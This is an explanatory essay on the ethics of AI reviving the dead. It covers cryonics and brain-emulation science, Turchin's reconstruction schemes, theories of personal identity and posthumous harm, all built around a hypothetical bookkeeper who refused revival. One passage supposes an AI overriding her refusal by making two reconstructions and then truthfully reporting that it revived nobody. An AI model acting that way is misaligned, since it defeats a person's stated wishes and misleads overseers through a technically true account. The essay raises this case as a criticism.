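# Consent, preference and the revival of the dead by AI

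## What is AI-driven revival, and why might someone refuse it?

AI-driven revival is the proposed use of advanced artificial intelligence to bring dead people back as conscious beings. An AI might repair a preserved brain, copy one into a computer, or rebuild a person from the traces they left. No existing technology could revive a dead person in any of these ways. The proposals come mostly from transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. Revival raises ethical questions familiar from medicine and the law of wills about what the living may do to someone who can no longer object, and whether it matters that the person objected while they could.

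Suppose a retired bookkeeper dies in 2040, aged eighty-four. She has left her brain to a research bank that studies dementia, and has written on the donation form that nobody is ever to use it to bring her back. The bank preserves the brain well. Two hundred years later, an AI has the form, the means to revive her, and good reason to think that she would be healthy and would enjoy herself.

Revival here means the return of a conscious person. A re-creation is a chatbot or video that imitates a dead person and that nobody assumes to be conscious. An objector is a dead person who refused revival in life, as the bookkeeper did, or who on good evidence would have refused it. Nearly everyone who has ever died belongs to the silent dead, who left no evidence of what they would have wanted.

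### How revival is supposed to work

The best-known proposal is cryonics, which means cooling the body, or only the head, soon after death and storing it until someone can repair it. At the temperature of liquid nitrogen, −196 °C, the chemistry of decay almost stops. But water forms crystals as it freezes, which damages cell membranes, so cryonics providers replace much of the brain's water with cryoprotectants, chemicals that let the tissue set as a glass (vitrification). These chemicals can poison cells. In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, the transhumanist researchers Turchin and Chernyakov doubt that anyone will simply thaw a patient and wake them. They expect a long repair, perhaps by nanorobots that enter the brain and mend it cell by cell.

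The repair needs the original brain, preserved well enough to determine how its cells were arranged. Turchin and Chernyakov borrow the term "information-theoretic death" for the point at which decay has made that arrangement impossible to recover. On this view, information-theoretic death is the kind that matters, and a person can be legally dead for a century without reaching it.

The best recent evidence comes from mice. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) took slices of the hippocampus, which the brain uses to form memories, loaded them with cryoprotectant and cooled them to −196 °C. They rewarmed the slices after between ten minutes and a week. Neurons fired again, and synapses, the contacts between neurons, passed signals. A burst of stimulation also strengthened the synapses in the lasting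 way that neuroscientists link to learning. They strengthened by 38 per cent, compared with 58 per cent in untreated slices, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

Whole brains were harder to preserve. The team vitrified mouse brains inside the skull, stored them for up to eight days and rewarmed them, and about one attempt in three gave tissue fit for testing. They did not revive any mice. They recorded from slices of the rewarmed brains, and such slices deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours anyway. German and colleagues say their results have limited bearing on cryonics because the mice had none of the damage that sets in around an ordinary death.

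One of their failures seems relevant, though. When they loaded the chemicals gradually through the blood vessels, the brains shrank to less than half their normal mass, and no synapse responded afterwards. According to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a 2026 essay on preservation methods, a successful cryonics perfusion also removes at least half of the brain's weight, because the chemicals pull water out of the tissue, and practitioners currently consider the shrinkage a good sign. A shrunken brain may still hold its information, so this doesn't rule out repair, but it suggests that repair would start from much worse tissue than the slices that recovered.

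Nectome, a startup in Portland, tries to preserve the brain's structure without keeping its cells alive. Its staff flush out the blood and pump in an aldehyde, a fixative that locks proteins in place, then add cryoprotectant and cool the brain to about −32 °C. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig to People* (2026) reports that in pigs, researchers found clean fine structure when they began within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, but clear cellular breakdown when they began closer to 18. In *Less Dead*, Nectome claims that its human protocol preserves every synapse in enough detail to keep long-term memories.

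Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist at Monash University, said on Clearer Thinking's *Should we try to live forever?* (2025) that preservation is the easier half of the job, but that there is no direct way to test whether it worked until someone manages revival. Zeleznikow-Johnston puts revival at least decades away. In a survey that Zeleznikow-Johnston ran with colleagues, neuroscientists gave a median chance of about 40 per cent that a brain preserved in this way could, in principle, be emulated. Physicians are less optimistic. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that 334 American doctors gave a median chance of 25.5 per cent that preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough information for revival. Although these are guesses about a technology that does not exist, and few deaths happen under ideal conditions,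 both estimates are well above zero.

Fixation kills cells for good, so the usual plan for a fixed brain is to scan it and run the result on a computer. Technicians would cut the brain into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one with an electron microscope. Software would then trace every neuron from section to section, and people would correct its mistakes. The product is a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neuron touches which and how many times. It does not include the strength of the signal at each contact or how learning changes that strength, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can one run a brain from the map of its connections?") in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука.

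*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists two further kinds of data needed to model a brain: molecular detail, such as which receptors sit at which synapse, and recordings of the brain at work, which researchers use to tune the model and then test it. A stored brain has no activity to record, so unless somebody made extensive recordings during the person's life, the AI would have to infer the brain's behaviour from its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem even in small animals.

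Brain mapping has advanced quickly from a very low base. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map to date, which covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. The map holds over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections, according to *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026). The largest human sample at comparable resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and human proofreaders have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Storing a scan of one whole human brain would take at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes).

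Running a brain map is a separate problem from making one. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, and its chief executive wrongly announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the brain model sent out simple commands such as "forward" or "left", and a separate body model, which other researchers had already built and trained to walk, carried them out. A short script of rules (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed) would have produced much the same video. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made the same point by training the wiring of a nematode worm, an animal with about 300 neurons, to walk a virtual fly body. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the virtual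 fly was not a full copy of a fly.

A map of the brain's wiring is still useful. Shiu and colleagues built the brain model that Eon later used in its fly, giving every neuron the same firing threshold because nobody can measure each neuron's own. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They then tested the model's predictions on living flies, and some held up while others failed, Троицкий вариант — Наука reports. So a wiring map with crude rules can recover part of how an insect feeds, but recovering a person is further off.

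Most of the dead left no brain, so the proposal for them is reconstruction from DNA and records, which Turchin (2018), in *Digital Immortality*, calls indirect mind uploading. It would use whatever survives, including the person's genome, letters, photographs, recordings, medical data and the memories of relatives. A future AI might start from a general model of a human mind and adjust it until it behaved as the dead person did. Or it might simulate the person's whole life, starting from their DNA and the conditions of their childhood, and correct the simulation wherever it departed from the known facts. By Turchin's strict standard, the reconstruction succeeds if it differs from the original by no more than a person changes over one night's sleep, roughly a 0.1 per cent loss. A milder standard allows the equivalent of forgetting the last year, which could mean losing more than half of one's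 memories.

Nothing so far comes near either standard, and Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model will reproduce her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event she never wrote down, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of her brain would find the memory or report that there was none. They call the language model a simulation, because it matches her outputs without reproducing their causes. A diary contains too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. More records would narrow the gap, though nobody knows how many would be enough, or whether the result would be the dead woman or somebody very like her.

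Turchin's most ambitious scheme is meant to get around the shortage by reviving everyone at once. His *You Only Live Twice* argues that to simulate one person's life properly, an AI must also simulate the hundreds of people that person encountered, and that a single fact can constrain many minds at once. For example, if a town had a tower, everyone in the town knew about it. The procedure has six steps.

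1. The AI gathers all surviving data about the past, from archives and DNA to whatever very fine archaeology can find.
2. It runs a simulation of human history from known starting conditions and steers the run towards known events. Homer has to write the *Iliad*.
3. When anyone in the simulation dies, it records the state of their mind.
4. It skips moments of unbearable suffering and computes only their after-effects.
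5. At the end it holds approximate models of most people who ever lived, each as they were at death.
6. It places these minds in a simulated afterlife, perhaps one that matches their religious expectations, and slowly teaches them where they really are.

Turchin thinks that the energy of a single solar system would be enough. No one has started on any of it, and the missing history is a bigger obstacle than the computing. Uncertainty about the past grows exponentially with distance in time, so a Bronze Age farmer would come out as a typical Bronze Age farmer with random details filled in. To get around this, Turchin hopes for a multiverse in which other civilisations run the same project, so that their random details happen to match our dead and ours match theirs. That may be coherent, but it requires taking a lot of physics on trust.

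### The case for a duty to revive

The oldest modern argument for reviving the dead comes from Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian thinker who held that the living owe their ancestors resurrection. He called this the common task of humanity and imagined that people would do it by collecting the atoms of the dead. Turchin adds an argument by induction. If the living revive one woman, she will be lonely and will have the same obligation towards her own parents. Reviving them passes the obligation back another generation, and so on until everyone has been revived. Turchin also uses these ties to answer the objection that it would be cheaper to create new, happy people. Societies look after the terminally ill, although raising healthy children would cost less, because people have bonds with particular others whom a newcomer can't replace.

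A more recent version of the argument leaves out the ancestors and relies on three cases. In the first, a girl's heart stops in intensive care, and doctors can restart it. In the second, the same girl is legally dead and in cryonic storage, and future doctors can bring her back. In the third, she died in 1930 and only a few bones remain, but the right technology can still restore her. Most people say the doctors should restart her heart in the first case. The argument is that nothing morally important changes in the other two, since the value of saving a life does not expire, and so resurrecting someone is a late rescue.

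The argument has some force, because people already accept that technology moves the line between dead and savable. A stopped heart used to mean death. But the argument assumes that the being who wakes in the third case is the girl, which a sceptic about reconstruction will deny. It also relies on a patient who has not said what she wants. Doctors restart an unconscious stranger's heart because they may presume that the stranger would want it, but in many countries they will not do so for an adult with a valid order against resuscitation. If revival is like intensive care, the same exception ought to apply. The three cases make a decent argument for reviving many of the dead who left no stated preference, but they do very little to show that anyone may revive the bookkeeper.

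Fedorov's version has a similar gap. A creditor can ordinarily cancel a debt, so an ancestor who refused resurrection seems to have released the living from theirs. Fedorov's followers could reply that the duty is owed to humanity as a whole, or that no one can waive a claim to life, but they would have to argue for that separately.

### Why someone might refuse

People have very different reasons for not wanting to be revived, and it would help an AI with the bookkeeper's form on file to know which was hers. Only some of these reasons depend on predictions, which may turn out to be false.

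Religious belief can provide either kind of reason. A believer may hold that only God should raise the dead, or that the person has already gone elsewhere and should be left there. Turchin's tailored afterlife is meant to accommodate such people by first showing them what their faith promised, then gradually telling them the truth. It's hard to imagine a devout objector being grateful for this, because she refused a human substitute for the resurrection she believed in and would be given one made to look like that resurrection.

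Someone might also refuse revival because she feels her life is complete. Turchin mentions people who have become bored with life and suggests that, in most cases, their problems have solutions. Living in a new century might well relieve boredom. But someone can love her life to the last day and still think that it should end among her own people, and that more of it would make it a worse story. Good news about the future does not answer her objection, which doesn't depend on how good the future will be.

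A death by suicide often doesn't mean that the person would refuse revival. Many such deaths come out of pain or a crisis that the person could not see past, and many people who survive an attempt are later glad to be alive. Turchin argues that a capable future society could mostly remedy unhappy love, humiliation and intense pain. The death is then evidence about the life the person was leaving, but fairly poor evidence about whether they would want a different one. For the remaining cases, Turchin would divide the person into a part that wants to live and a part that does not, and switch off the second. This seems to override the person's refusal rather than respect it, since nobody consults the part that objected.

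Fear of the future is the reason most open to correction. An objector might expect poverty, loneliness among strangers, or an AI that revives people in order to torment them. If the AI holding her brain is benevolent, she was wrong about what frightened her. Turchin also claims that refusing out of fear of a hostile AI defeats itself, because kind AIs will obey the refusal and cruel ones won't, which raises the chance that a cruel one revives her. But refusing only prevents kind revivals; it doesn't make a cruel one more likely. Turchin's claim works only if a person should expect to find herself among her future copies in proportion to their number, so that each copy revived by a kind AI lowers her chance of being one revived by a cruel AI. Turchin accepts that assumption, but an objector need not.

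Finally, some people dislike the idea of being copied because they think the model would be someone else. In *Digital Immortality*, Turchin names this as a main reason why people do not want reconstruction. A person who believes this is refusing to let others use her brain or her letters to make a stranger with her memories, and she doesn't think she is being offered more life. The historical simulation raises another objection, since Turchin admits that an exact copy would have to go through all the suffering of the original life again, and that leaving out any of the horrors would make the result less faithful.

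Turchin makes an exception for people who refuse to be simulated. Wherever they appear in other people's lives, the AI would replace them with unconscious stand-ins, like the non-player characters in a video game. This might work for a passer-by. But the bookkeeper was married for fifty years, and her stand-in would have to model her very closely to leave her husband's mind as it was. Nobody knows whether a model that close could still be unconscious. If it couldn't, reviving her husband would mean simulating her against her wishes.

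### Welfare and consent

These refusals involve two different complaints: that revival would be bad for the person, and that she did not allow it. Philosophers discuss the first in terms of welfare, or well-being, which means how well a life goes for the person living it. Welfare is separate from how useful a life is to others or how admirable it is, so an admirable life can still be miserable.

Hedonism, one of three standard accounts of welfare, holds that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for a person in themselves. On this view, money, friends and truth matter to her welfare only through how they make her feel.

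According to the preference-satisfaction theory, also called desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that what she wants actually happens. Believing that it has happened is not enough. A man who wants a faithful wife is therefore worse off if his wife is secretly unfaithful, however content he feels.

According to objective-list theories, several things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Pleasure is usually on the list too. Defenders disagree about what else belongs there and how to weigh the items when they conflict.

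Consent is an act by which a person permits others to do something to her that they would otherwise have no right to do. It counts only if she understands what she is agreeing to, is capable of deciding, and decides freely. A person can want something, or benefit from it, without having consented to it.

Suppose a woman agrees to an operation on her knee. While she is under anaesthetic, the surgeon notices a mole on her thigh and cuts it out without having asked her. The mole turns out to be an early cancer, and removing it saves her life. The knee operation goes badly and leaves her with a limp. Whether she agreed to each procedure is a separate question from whether it was good for her. She could be thankful to be alive and still reasonably complain that the surgeon should have woken her and asked.

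## Would the revived being be the person who died?

Suppose the AI goes ahead with the revival, and a healthy woman wakes up remembering a fifty-year marriage and a career in bookkeeping. If she is the bookkeeper, the AI has overridden a refusal she made about her own life. But she may be a replica, a new person who closely resembles the bookkeeper and wrongly believes that she once signed a donation form. In that case the bookkeeper is still dead, the new woman's life adds nothing good or bad to the bookkeeper's, and the AI has used the bookkeeper's brain to make a stranger against her wishes. The AI's action might be wrong in either case, but for different reasons.

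Philosophers call this a question of numerical identity, meaning whether the woman who died and the woman who wakes are one person or two. Resemblance does not settle it. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Ordinary speech can mislead here. When people say that a friend is "not the same person" after a stroke, they mean that she has changed, which assumes that she still exists.

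### Three views of identity

On the psychological view, a person continues as whoever inherits her mind in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls a later being psychologically connected to an earlier one if her mental states exist in large part because of the earlier one's, through the right sort of cause. The two are psychologically continuous if a chain of such connections links them. The mental states include beliefs and preferences as well as memories. Memory alone is not enough, since nobody remembers dreamless sleep, and an old woman who has forgotten her student days was still that student. Defenders of the view disagree about which causes are of the right sort, and in particular about whether copying the contents of one brain into another would qualify.

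On the biological view, a person survives only if her living body, or at least her brain, does. Many who hold this view are animalists, who think that each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal does. This fits ordinary life well, because in every actual case where we say someone survived or died, an animal did too. It also lets an adult say she was once a twelve-week foetus, even though it had no psychology for her to inherit.

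On a further-fact view, identity is something beyond continuity of mind or body. Some who hold this view believe in souls, while others claim only that no list of conditions could guarantee that someone has survived. Continuity is then evidence of survival, but it can mislead.

In the 2020 survey of philosophers reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 44 per cent accepted or leaned towards the psychological view, 19 per cent the biological view and 15 per cent a further-fact view. Asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 27 per cent called it survival and 54 per cent called it death. Apparently many philosophers favour the psychological view but would not expect to survive an upload. They may doubt that the emulation would be conscious, or that copying is the right sort of cause of psychological continuity.

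Derek Parfit thought identity matters less than people suppose. His paper *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995) describes a Teletransporter that records the state of every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body, and radios the information to Mars, where a second machine builds a perfect copy. Some people regard this as a fast way to travel, while others think the traveller dies and only a replica arrives.

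Parfit's case for caring less about which of them is right relies on an imagined operation. Surgeons move each half of a woman's brain into a different empty head, and two people wake up, Lefty and Righty, each psychologically continuous with her. They can't both be her, because then they would be the same person, and they are two people. Many psychological theorists therefore add a non-branching rule, by which a later person is you only if nobody else is continuous with you at the same time. But this means that the operation kills the woman, although she would have lived if the surgeons had destroyed one half of her brain. It would be very strange for her to ask them to destroy half her brain for that reason. Parfit concludes that she has no reason to want to continue existing for its own sake, but that she does have reason to want someone in the future to be psychologically continuous with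 her, whether or not that person is her. In an earlier paper, Parfit suggested that our feeling that "Would it be me?" must have an answer may come from how much we care, rather than from any further fact.

### Repair, scanning and reconstruction

Repairing the original brain is the easiest case. If technicians can reactivate it, Chalmers finds it natural to compare the patient to someone waking from a long coma. Whether she was dead in the meantime is a separate question. *Death* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002, revised July 2026) distinguishes suspended lives from restored ones. A frozen embryo's life is suspended. The embryo is not dead, because it keeps the capacity to live and needs only warming. Something that loses that capacity and later regains it has died and had its life restored.

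The vitrified slices of mouse brain that fired again after rewarming look like tissue whose life was suspended. A brain that nanorobots must rebuild cell by cell is more like a corpse in the entry's imaginary Corpse Reanimator, which moves the molecules back to where they were before death and restarts them. If the bookkeeper's life were only suspended, she would be closer to an unconscious patient with a recorded refusal of treatment than to a dead woman.

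It is less clear that restoration brings anyone back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a Disassembler-Reassembler, a device that chops a person into cells or atoms, stores them, and later puts them back exactly as they were. According to the 2014 version, many of us will say that the person would survive this. The 2026 version says that survival is far from obvious, and that on the entry's own account of material objects, the chopping ends the person's existence for good. On that account, an object can survive a change of parts only if it happens a little at a time. A slow repair that left most of the brain in place might therefore preserve the bookkeeper, but cutting her brain into thin sections would not.

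Animalists have another reason for doubt, because the bookkeeper donated only her brain. Most of them think that after a brain transplant, the donor stays behind with an empty head and the recipient has gained an organ. If so, a woman who wakes in a new body with the bookkeeper's mended brain is somebody else. A few "new animalists" disagree because they think an organism can shrink to the size of its brain and then acquire new parts.

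Revival from a brain scan also raises the question of whether the emulation would be conscious at all. Chalmers argues that an emulation with exactly the same causal organisation as the brain would be. Suppose doctors replace a woman's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. She behaves as she always did and says that she feels fine. It's hard to believe that her experience vanishes when they replace one particular neuron. If it fades gradually instead, she may at some point have lost all visual experience while sincerely reporting that nothing has changed. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that her consciousness stays intact throughout.

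The same procedure also gives some reason to think she would remain the same person. If no single replacement kills her, the whole series doesn't either, and it seems to make no difference in principle whether the series takes months or seconds. Replacing the whole brain at once might then preserve her too.

Chalmers sets a second argument against this one. In it, technicians scan a man called Dave without harming him, then start up a digital Dave. The man they scanned is surely still Dave, so the digital one isn't. Destroying the man's body wouldn't seem to change that. One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, as closest-continuer theories hold. But then whether Dave survives depends on what happens to somebody else.

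Chalmers leans towards optimism, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. He considers gradual replacement the safest method, but it needs a working brain, so it can't be used if the bank fixed the bookkeeper's brain with aldehyde.

Chalmers treats reconstruction from records much like uploading from a scan. Suppose an AI rebuilt Einstein from his writings, recordings and DNA, closely enough to match the organisation of his brain. An optimist would say it was as if Einstein had woken from a coma, while a pessimist would say that he was still dead and the AI had made a copy. Chalmers expects people who accept one procedure to accept the other.

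This seems too quick, at least for the psychological view, which requires the new person's mental states to exist in large part because of the dead person's. The beliefs that an AI recovers from the bookkeeper's letters come from her mind, but whatever it invents to fill the gaps does not. Turchin gives the example of Bob, who wants his dead friend back but cannot remember whether his name was John Smith or John Simpson. Bob tosses a quantum coin and gets Simpson. The person he gets back looks like his friend, who was actually John Smith. A real reconstruction might lack gigabytes of information about a mind, so the AI would have to guess far more than a surname. Someone could reasonably accept the scan as survival and reject the reconstruction.

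On a further-fact view, no method can guarantee that the revived being is the person who died, and nobody could check whether it is. Turchin suggests that if souls exist, a person's soul could return to a sufficiently advanced replica. This may be possible, but a believer who refused revival has no particular reason to expect it.

### Two tests for a good enough copy

Turchin argues that if there are no souls, a copy-friendly theory of identity is probably true. On this theory, a being is the original person if it could not tell from its own experiences whether it is the original or a copy, even if it could somehow compare the two. The inference from the absence of souls to this theory is weak, because an animalist can deny both that souls exist and that a copy would be the same person.

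The test also relies on how things seem to the person from the inside, which can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that scans whoever steps into one box and assembles a perfect duplicate in another. Two people wake up, and neither can tell which of them stepped in. Both pass Turchin's test, though one of them has existed for only a minute. Turchin could reply that there is nothing for either to be wrong about, since Turchin defines a person's identity as her uncertainty about where she is among her copies. But suppose someone replaces Charlie's memories with accurate memories of Guy Fawkes's life. He might seem to himself to be Fawkes, but it is at least as natural to say that he is Charlie with someone else's memories.

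In *Digital Immortality*, Turchin had proposed consulting the original instead. A living woman would examine her future model's experiences and decide whether she recognised herself. Since she can't do this, the AI would have to predict her answer. This version at least gives the dead person a say, but the bookkeeper might recognise every memory and still say a stranger was having them.

In *Resurrecting all humans ever lived as a technical problem*, the blogger RomanS proposes that an AI measure how much a person changed over some period of years and accept any reconstruction that differs from that person by less. RomanS reasons that most people believe they are mostly the same person they were some years ago, although their minds have changed. In a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, RomanS used a period of one year.

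This is a sensible standard of accuracy, since it would be odd to require a reconstruction to match the bookkeeper more closely than she matched herself last spring. But it has serious problems as a test of identity. A year's changes happened to her, and each grew out of what came before, whereas a reconstruction's errors come from guessing. Even an exact match would not be enough to establish identity, since Chalmers's twin is exactly like him but is still a different person.

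The test can also give contradictory answers when repeated. Suppose an AI reconstructs the bookkeeper, then reconstructs that reconstruction, and so on sixty times, with each version within the tolerance when compared with the one before. If each version is the same person as the one before, the sixtieth is the bookkeeper. But it could fail the test by a wide margin when compared with her directly.

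A small difference can still be important. A reconstruction could match the bookkeeper in everything except that it wanted to live, and one LessWrong reader objected that this would either create a different person or amount to mind control.

Death and being the same person may be matters of degree, with no cut-off to find. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, imagines a conscious robot called Shriya who dies in a parachuting accident. A week later, technicians restore her from a five-month-old backup. She has lost some memories and must retake her knitting course, but this hardly seems like death. She would lose more if the backup were ten years old, and restoring her from one made when she was five would be much more like death. Schwitzgebel thinks errors in the backup also matter by degree. Small errors are acceptable, because people change in small, arbitrary ways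 from day to day, but with huge ones the result merely resembles Shriya.

Supporters of reconstruction tend to welcome even a partial match. According to *Resurrection through simulation*, if bringing back a specific historical person is better than creating a hypothetical one, then a partial match is also better, "and the closer the better". For someone who refused to be revived, a closer match may be worse, because it brings the AI nearer to doing what she refused.

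Treating identity as a matter of degree also makes it harder to say whose refusal it was. Suppose the best records of the bookkeeper date from her fifties, before she refused, and the AI rebuilds her as she was then. The woman who wakes doesn't remember refusing. Schwitzgebel discusses a similar case, in which Shriya promised in July to give lectures in China, but the restored Shriya, whose memories stop in March, dreads going. Schwitzgebel thinks perhaps she should go, but maybe not if the backup were five years old. The bookkeeper's refusal might likewise weaken as the gap grows. But a promise is a burden on the person who wakes, whereas the refusal was an instruction to everyone else, so I wouldn't rely too heavily on the comparison.

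### Two bookkeepers

If two laboratories, neither aware of the other, rebuilt the bookkeeper equally well from the same records, both women could pass Turchin's test and RomanS's. But they couldn't both be the bookkeeper, for the same reason that Lefty and Righty can't both be the surgical patient.

RomanS holds that two identical minds are one mind, just as two identical binary numbers are one number. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object that can have many instances, as a book can have many copies, and RomanS's view carries the same commitment. But if one of two women with identical minds burns her hand, she is in pain and the other is not, which is hard to say of a number. In any case, their minds stop being identical as soon as their experiences differ.

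RomanS suggests that if an AI cannot tell which of billions of slightly different reconstructions is Archimedes, it could run them all and let them live, and one of them will be Archimedes. By RomanS's own tolerance test, though, a great many of them would count as him. A LessWrong reader pointed out that the technique would work just as well while Archimedes was still alive, and doubted that seeing his double would ease his fear of death.

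The non-branching rule avoids the contradiction, but it gives the AI an absurd loophole. Suppose a single reconstruction would be the bookkeeper, so that making it would override her refusal. If the AI makes two, neither is the bookkeeper, and it can truthfully report that it has revived nobody. Her refusal is then not worth much, because anyone can get round it by making two reconstructions instead of one.

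Some philosophers say that whenever a person is going to divide, two people were there all along, sharing one body until the split. On this view, two bookkeepers signed the form, and the AI has overridden them both. This closes the loophole, but it makes the number of people who sat at a desk in 2040 depend on events two centuries later.

Parfit's view handles the loophole more naturally. If psychological continuity is what matters, then whatever reasons the bookkeeper had to care about her own future apply to each of the two women, and the AI gains nothing by making a second woman. It is less clear whether her authority over her own life extends to two people who, strictly speaking, are not her.

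### Why a replica may still break the refusal

Even if a scan can only produce a replica, making one may still go against the bookkeeper's form, depending on what she refused. If she refused only to be brought back, the form doesn't rule out scanning, because scanning can't bring her back. But someone who writes "do not re-create me" may well be objecting to anyone's making a being with her face and her memories, and a replica is enough to frustrate that wish. Some people refuse because they think a copy would be somebody else, and their wish is frustrated precisely when they are right. This can happen without their finding out, as a husband's wish for a faithful wife is frustrated if she is secretly unfaithful.

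According to a comment on RomanS's essay, the occultist Aleister Crowley formally asked not to be resurrected. RomanS would resurrect him anyway, arguing that Crowley did not know what the future could offer and could choose to die again. But if the revived being were a replica, the choice to die again would belong to someone who had never refused resurrection, and Crowley's request would already have been overridden.

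## Can anything that happens after death be good or bad for the person who died?

Suppose nobody ever revives the bookkeeper. She gave her brain to the bank because she wanted it to help people with dementia. In 2041, a year after her death, the staff run short of freezer space and throw the brain away before anyone has studied it. She has no afterlife and never finds out. Was this bad for her?

In *Posthumous Harm*, a chapter for the forthcoming *Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Harm*, Heathwood (2026) suspects that most people would say no. But the Prindle Institute (2026), discussing an AI re-creation of the late actor Val Kilmer, observes that most of us think it wrong to cremate someone who asked for burial, and that sometimes the only thing that seems to make it wrong is the harm to the dead person.

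Two of the three standard accounts of welfare allow that events after death can harm the person who died. On the simplest preference-satisfaction theory, it is bad for the bookkeeper if something she wanted doesn't happen, whether or not she is alive at the time. An objective-list theorist might hold that false beliefs are bad for whoever has them. If the bookkeeper died believing her brain would be useful, the staff made one more of her beliefs false. Hedonists have to say the staff did nothing bad for her, since the dead feel neither pleasure nor pain.

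A hedonist can still think that death itself is bad for people, because it takes away pleasures they would otherwise have had, but whether events after death can be bad for them is a separate question. The word "harm" can also cause confusion. If harming someone means making her worse off than she was before, the definition alone may rule out harming the dead, who perhaps have no level of welfare. The philosopher Fred Feldman prefers to ask whether an event is bad for a person, meaning that her life would have been better without it.

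### Harm that nobody feels

The main argument for posthumous harm starts from the claim that living people can be harmed by things they never find out about. Aristotle remarked that people think good and evil exist for a dead man as much as for a living one who is unaware of them. His examples were honours, dishonours and the fortunes of a man's children. Thomas Nagel's example is a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back, while people who despise him are polite to his face. His life still seems unfortunate, even though he never finds out or suffers for it.

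If so, an event can be bad for someone without affecting her experience. The fact that the dead feel nothing is then no reason to think that nothing can be bad for them. So it may have been bad for the bookkeeper that the staff threw her brain away. Heathwood calls this the argument from unfelt harm.

The argument needs a harm that is unfelt as well as unknown. Joel Feinberg, who wrote some of the first long discussions of the subject, imagined that someone libelled him among people whose good opinion he wanted, and that he never learned of it. Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, points out that such a victim might still feel the effects, which might be what harm him. He might stop receiving invitations, for instance. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* has a cleaner example, in which someone's daughter dies in India without the parent's knowledge. If the news never arrives,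 the parent's mind and body need not change, but most parents would call the death a terrible thing to have happened to them.

One way to resist the argument is to accept the experience requirement, on which nothing is good or bad for someone unless her experience would have been different without it. Shelly Kagan has asked how something could benefit a person if it never affects her. Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, accepts the implication that a wife who cheats and keeps it secret for ever wrongs her husband but doesn't harm him.

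Robert Nozick's experience machine is a famous case against the requirement that something must affect a person's experience to be good or bad for them. Scientists float you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Many people think they would be better off with a real life that felt exactly the same, although they could never tell which one they were living. If they are right, welfare depends on more than experience.

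Some philosophers argue in the opposite direction. They find it absurd that anything could be bad for the dead, and conclude that unfelt harm must be impossible for the living too. This view is consistent but hard to accept, because it implies that Nagel's betrayed man is no worse off than a man whose friends really do like him, so long as the two lives feel the same.

Someone could also agree that the betrayed man is badly off but object that he is alive. According to the existence requirement, something can be in itself bad for a person at a time only if she exists at that time, and the bookkeeper doesn't exist in 2041. Epicurus similarly argued that death has not come while we exist, and that we no longer exist once it has. Heathwood calls this the problem of the missing subject.

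The words "in itself" matter because the cause of a harm can come before its victim exists. Heathwood imagines a company that dumps toxic waste near the house where a child called Jules will be born two years later. The dumping may be bad for Jules because it can make Jules ill later. But the bookkeeper has no later life for the staff to affect.

### When would the harm happen?

Anyone who thinks the staff harmed the bookkeeper should be able to say when. Luper (2013), in *Retroactive Harms and Wrongs*, sets out the argument that there is no good answer. If something harms her, it harms her at some time. That time can't be after her death, because she doesn't exist then. It can't be during her life either, because an event in 2041 would have to cause something earlier. So, on this argument, nothing that happens after death is good or bad for the person who died.

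One response places the harm in 2041 and rejects the existence requirement. Harriet Baber takes this view, and Christopher Frugé has come to accept it. But it's hard to say for whom things are going badly in 2041. The view also gives odd results for the living if it always dates the harm to the time of the wanted event. Heathwood imagines Fabienne, a new baseball fan, who learns that the Los Angeles Dodgers played in the 2018 World Series and wants them to have won. They lost, so on this view the loss was bad for Fabienne in 2018, when she had no interest in baseball.

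Other philosophers look for something that outlasts the person and can suffer the harm in her place. Feinberg once suggested her interests, but later gave this up because it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right". Daniel Sperling proposed a non-material "Human Subject" that always exists. In earlier work, Frugé suggested that we continue to exist after death as abstract objects. But an abstract object isn't conscious, and it is hard to see how things could go well or badly for it. Even if they could, what was bad for the object would be bad for the bookkeeper only if she were that object.

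Raymond Belliotti makes a more modest proposal, that events after a person's death can make her biography better or worse. It's natural to say that the story of the bookkeeper's life includes what happened to her brain. But Belliotti admits that making her biography worse is not the same as harming her.

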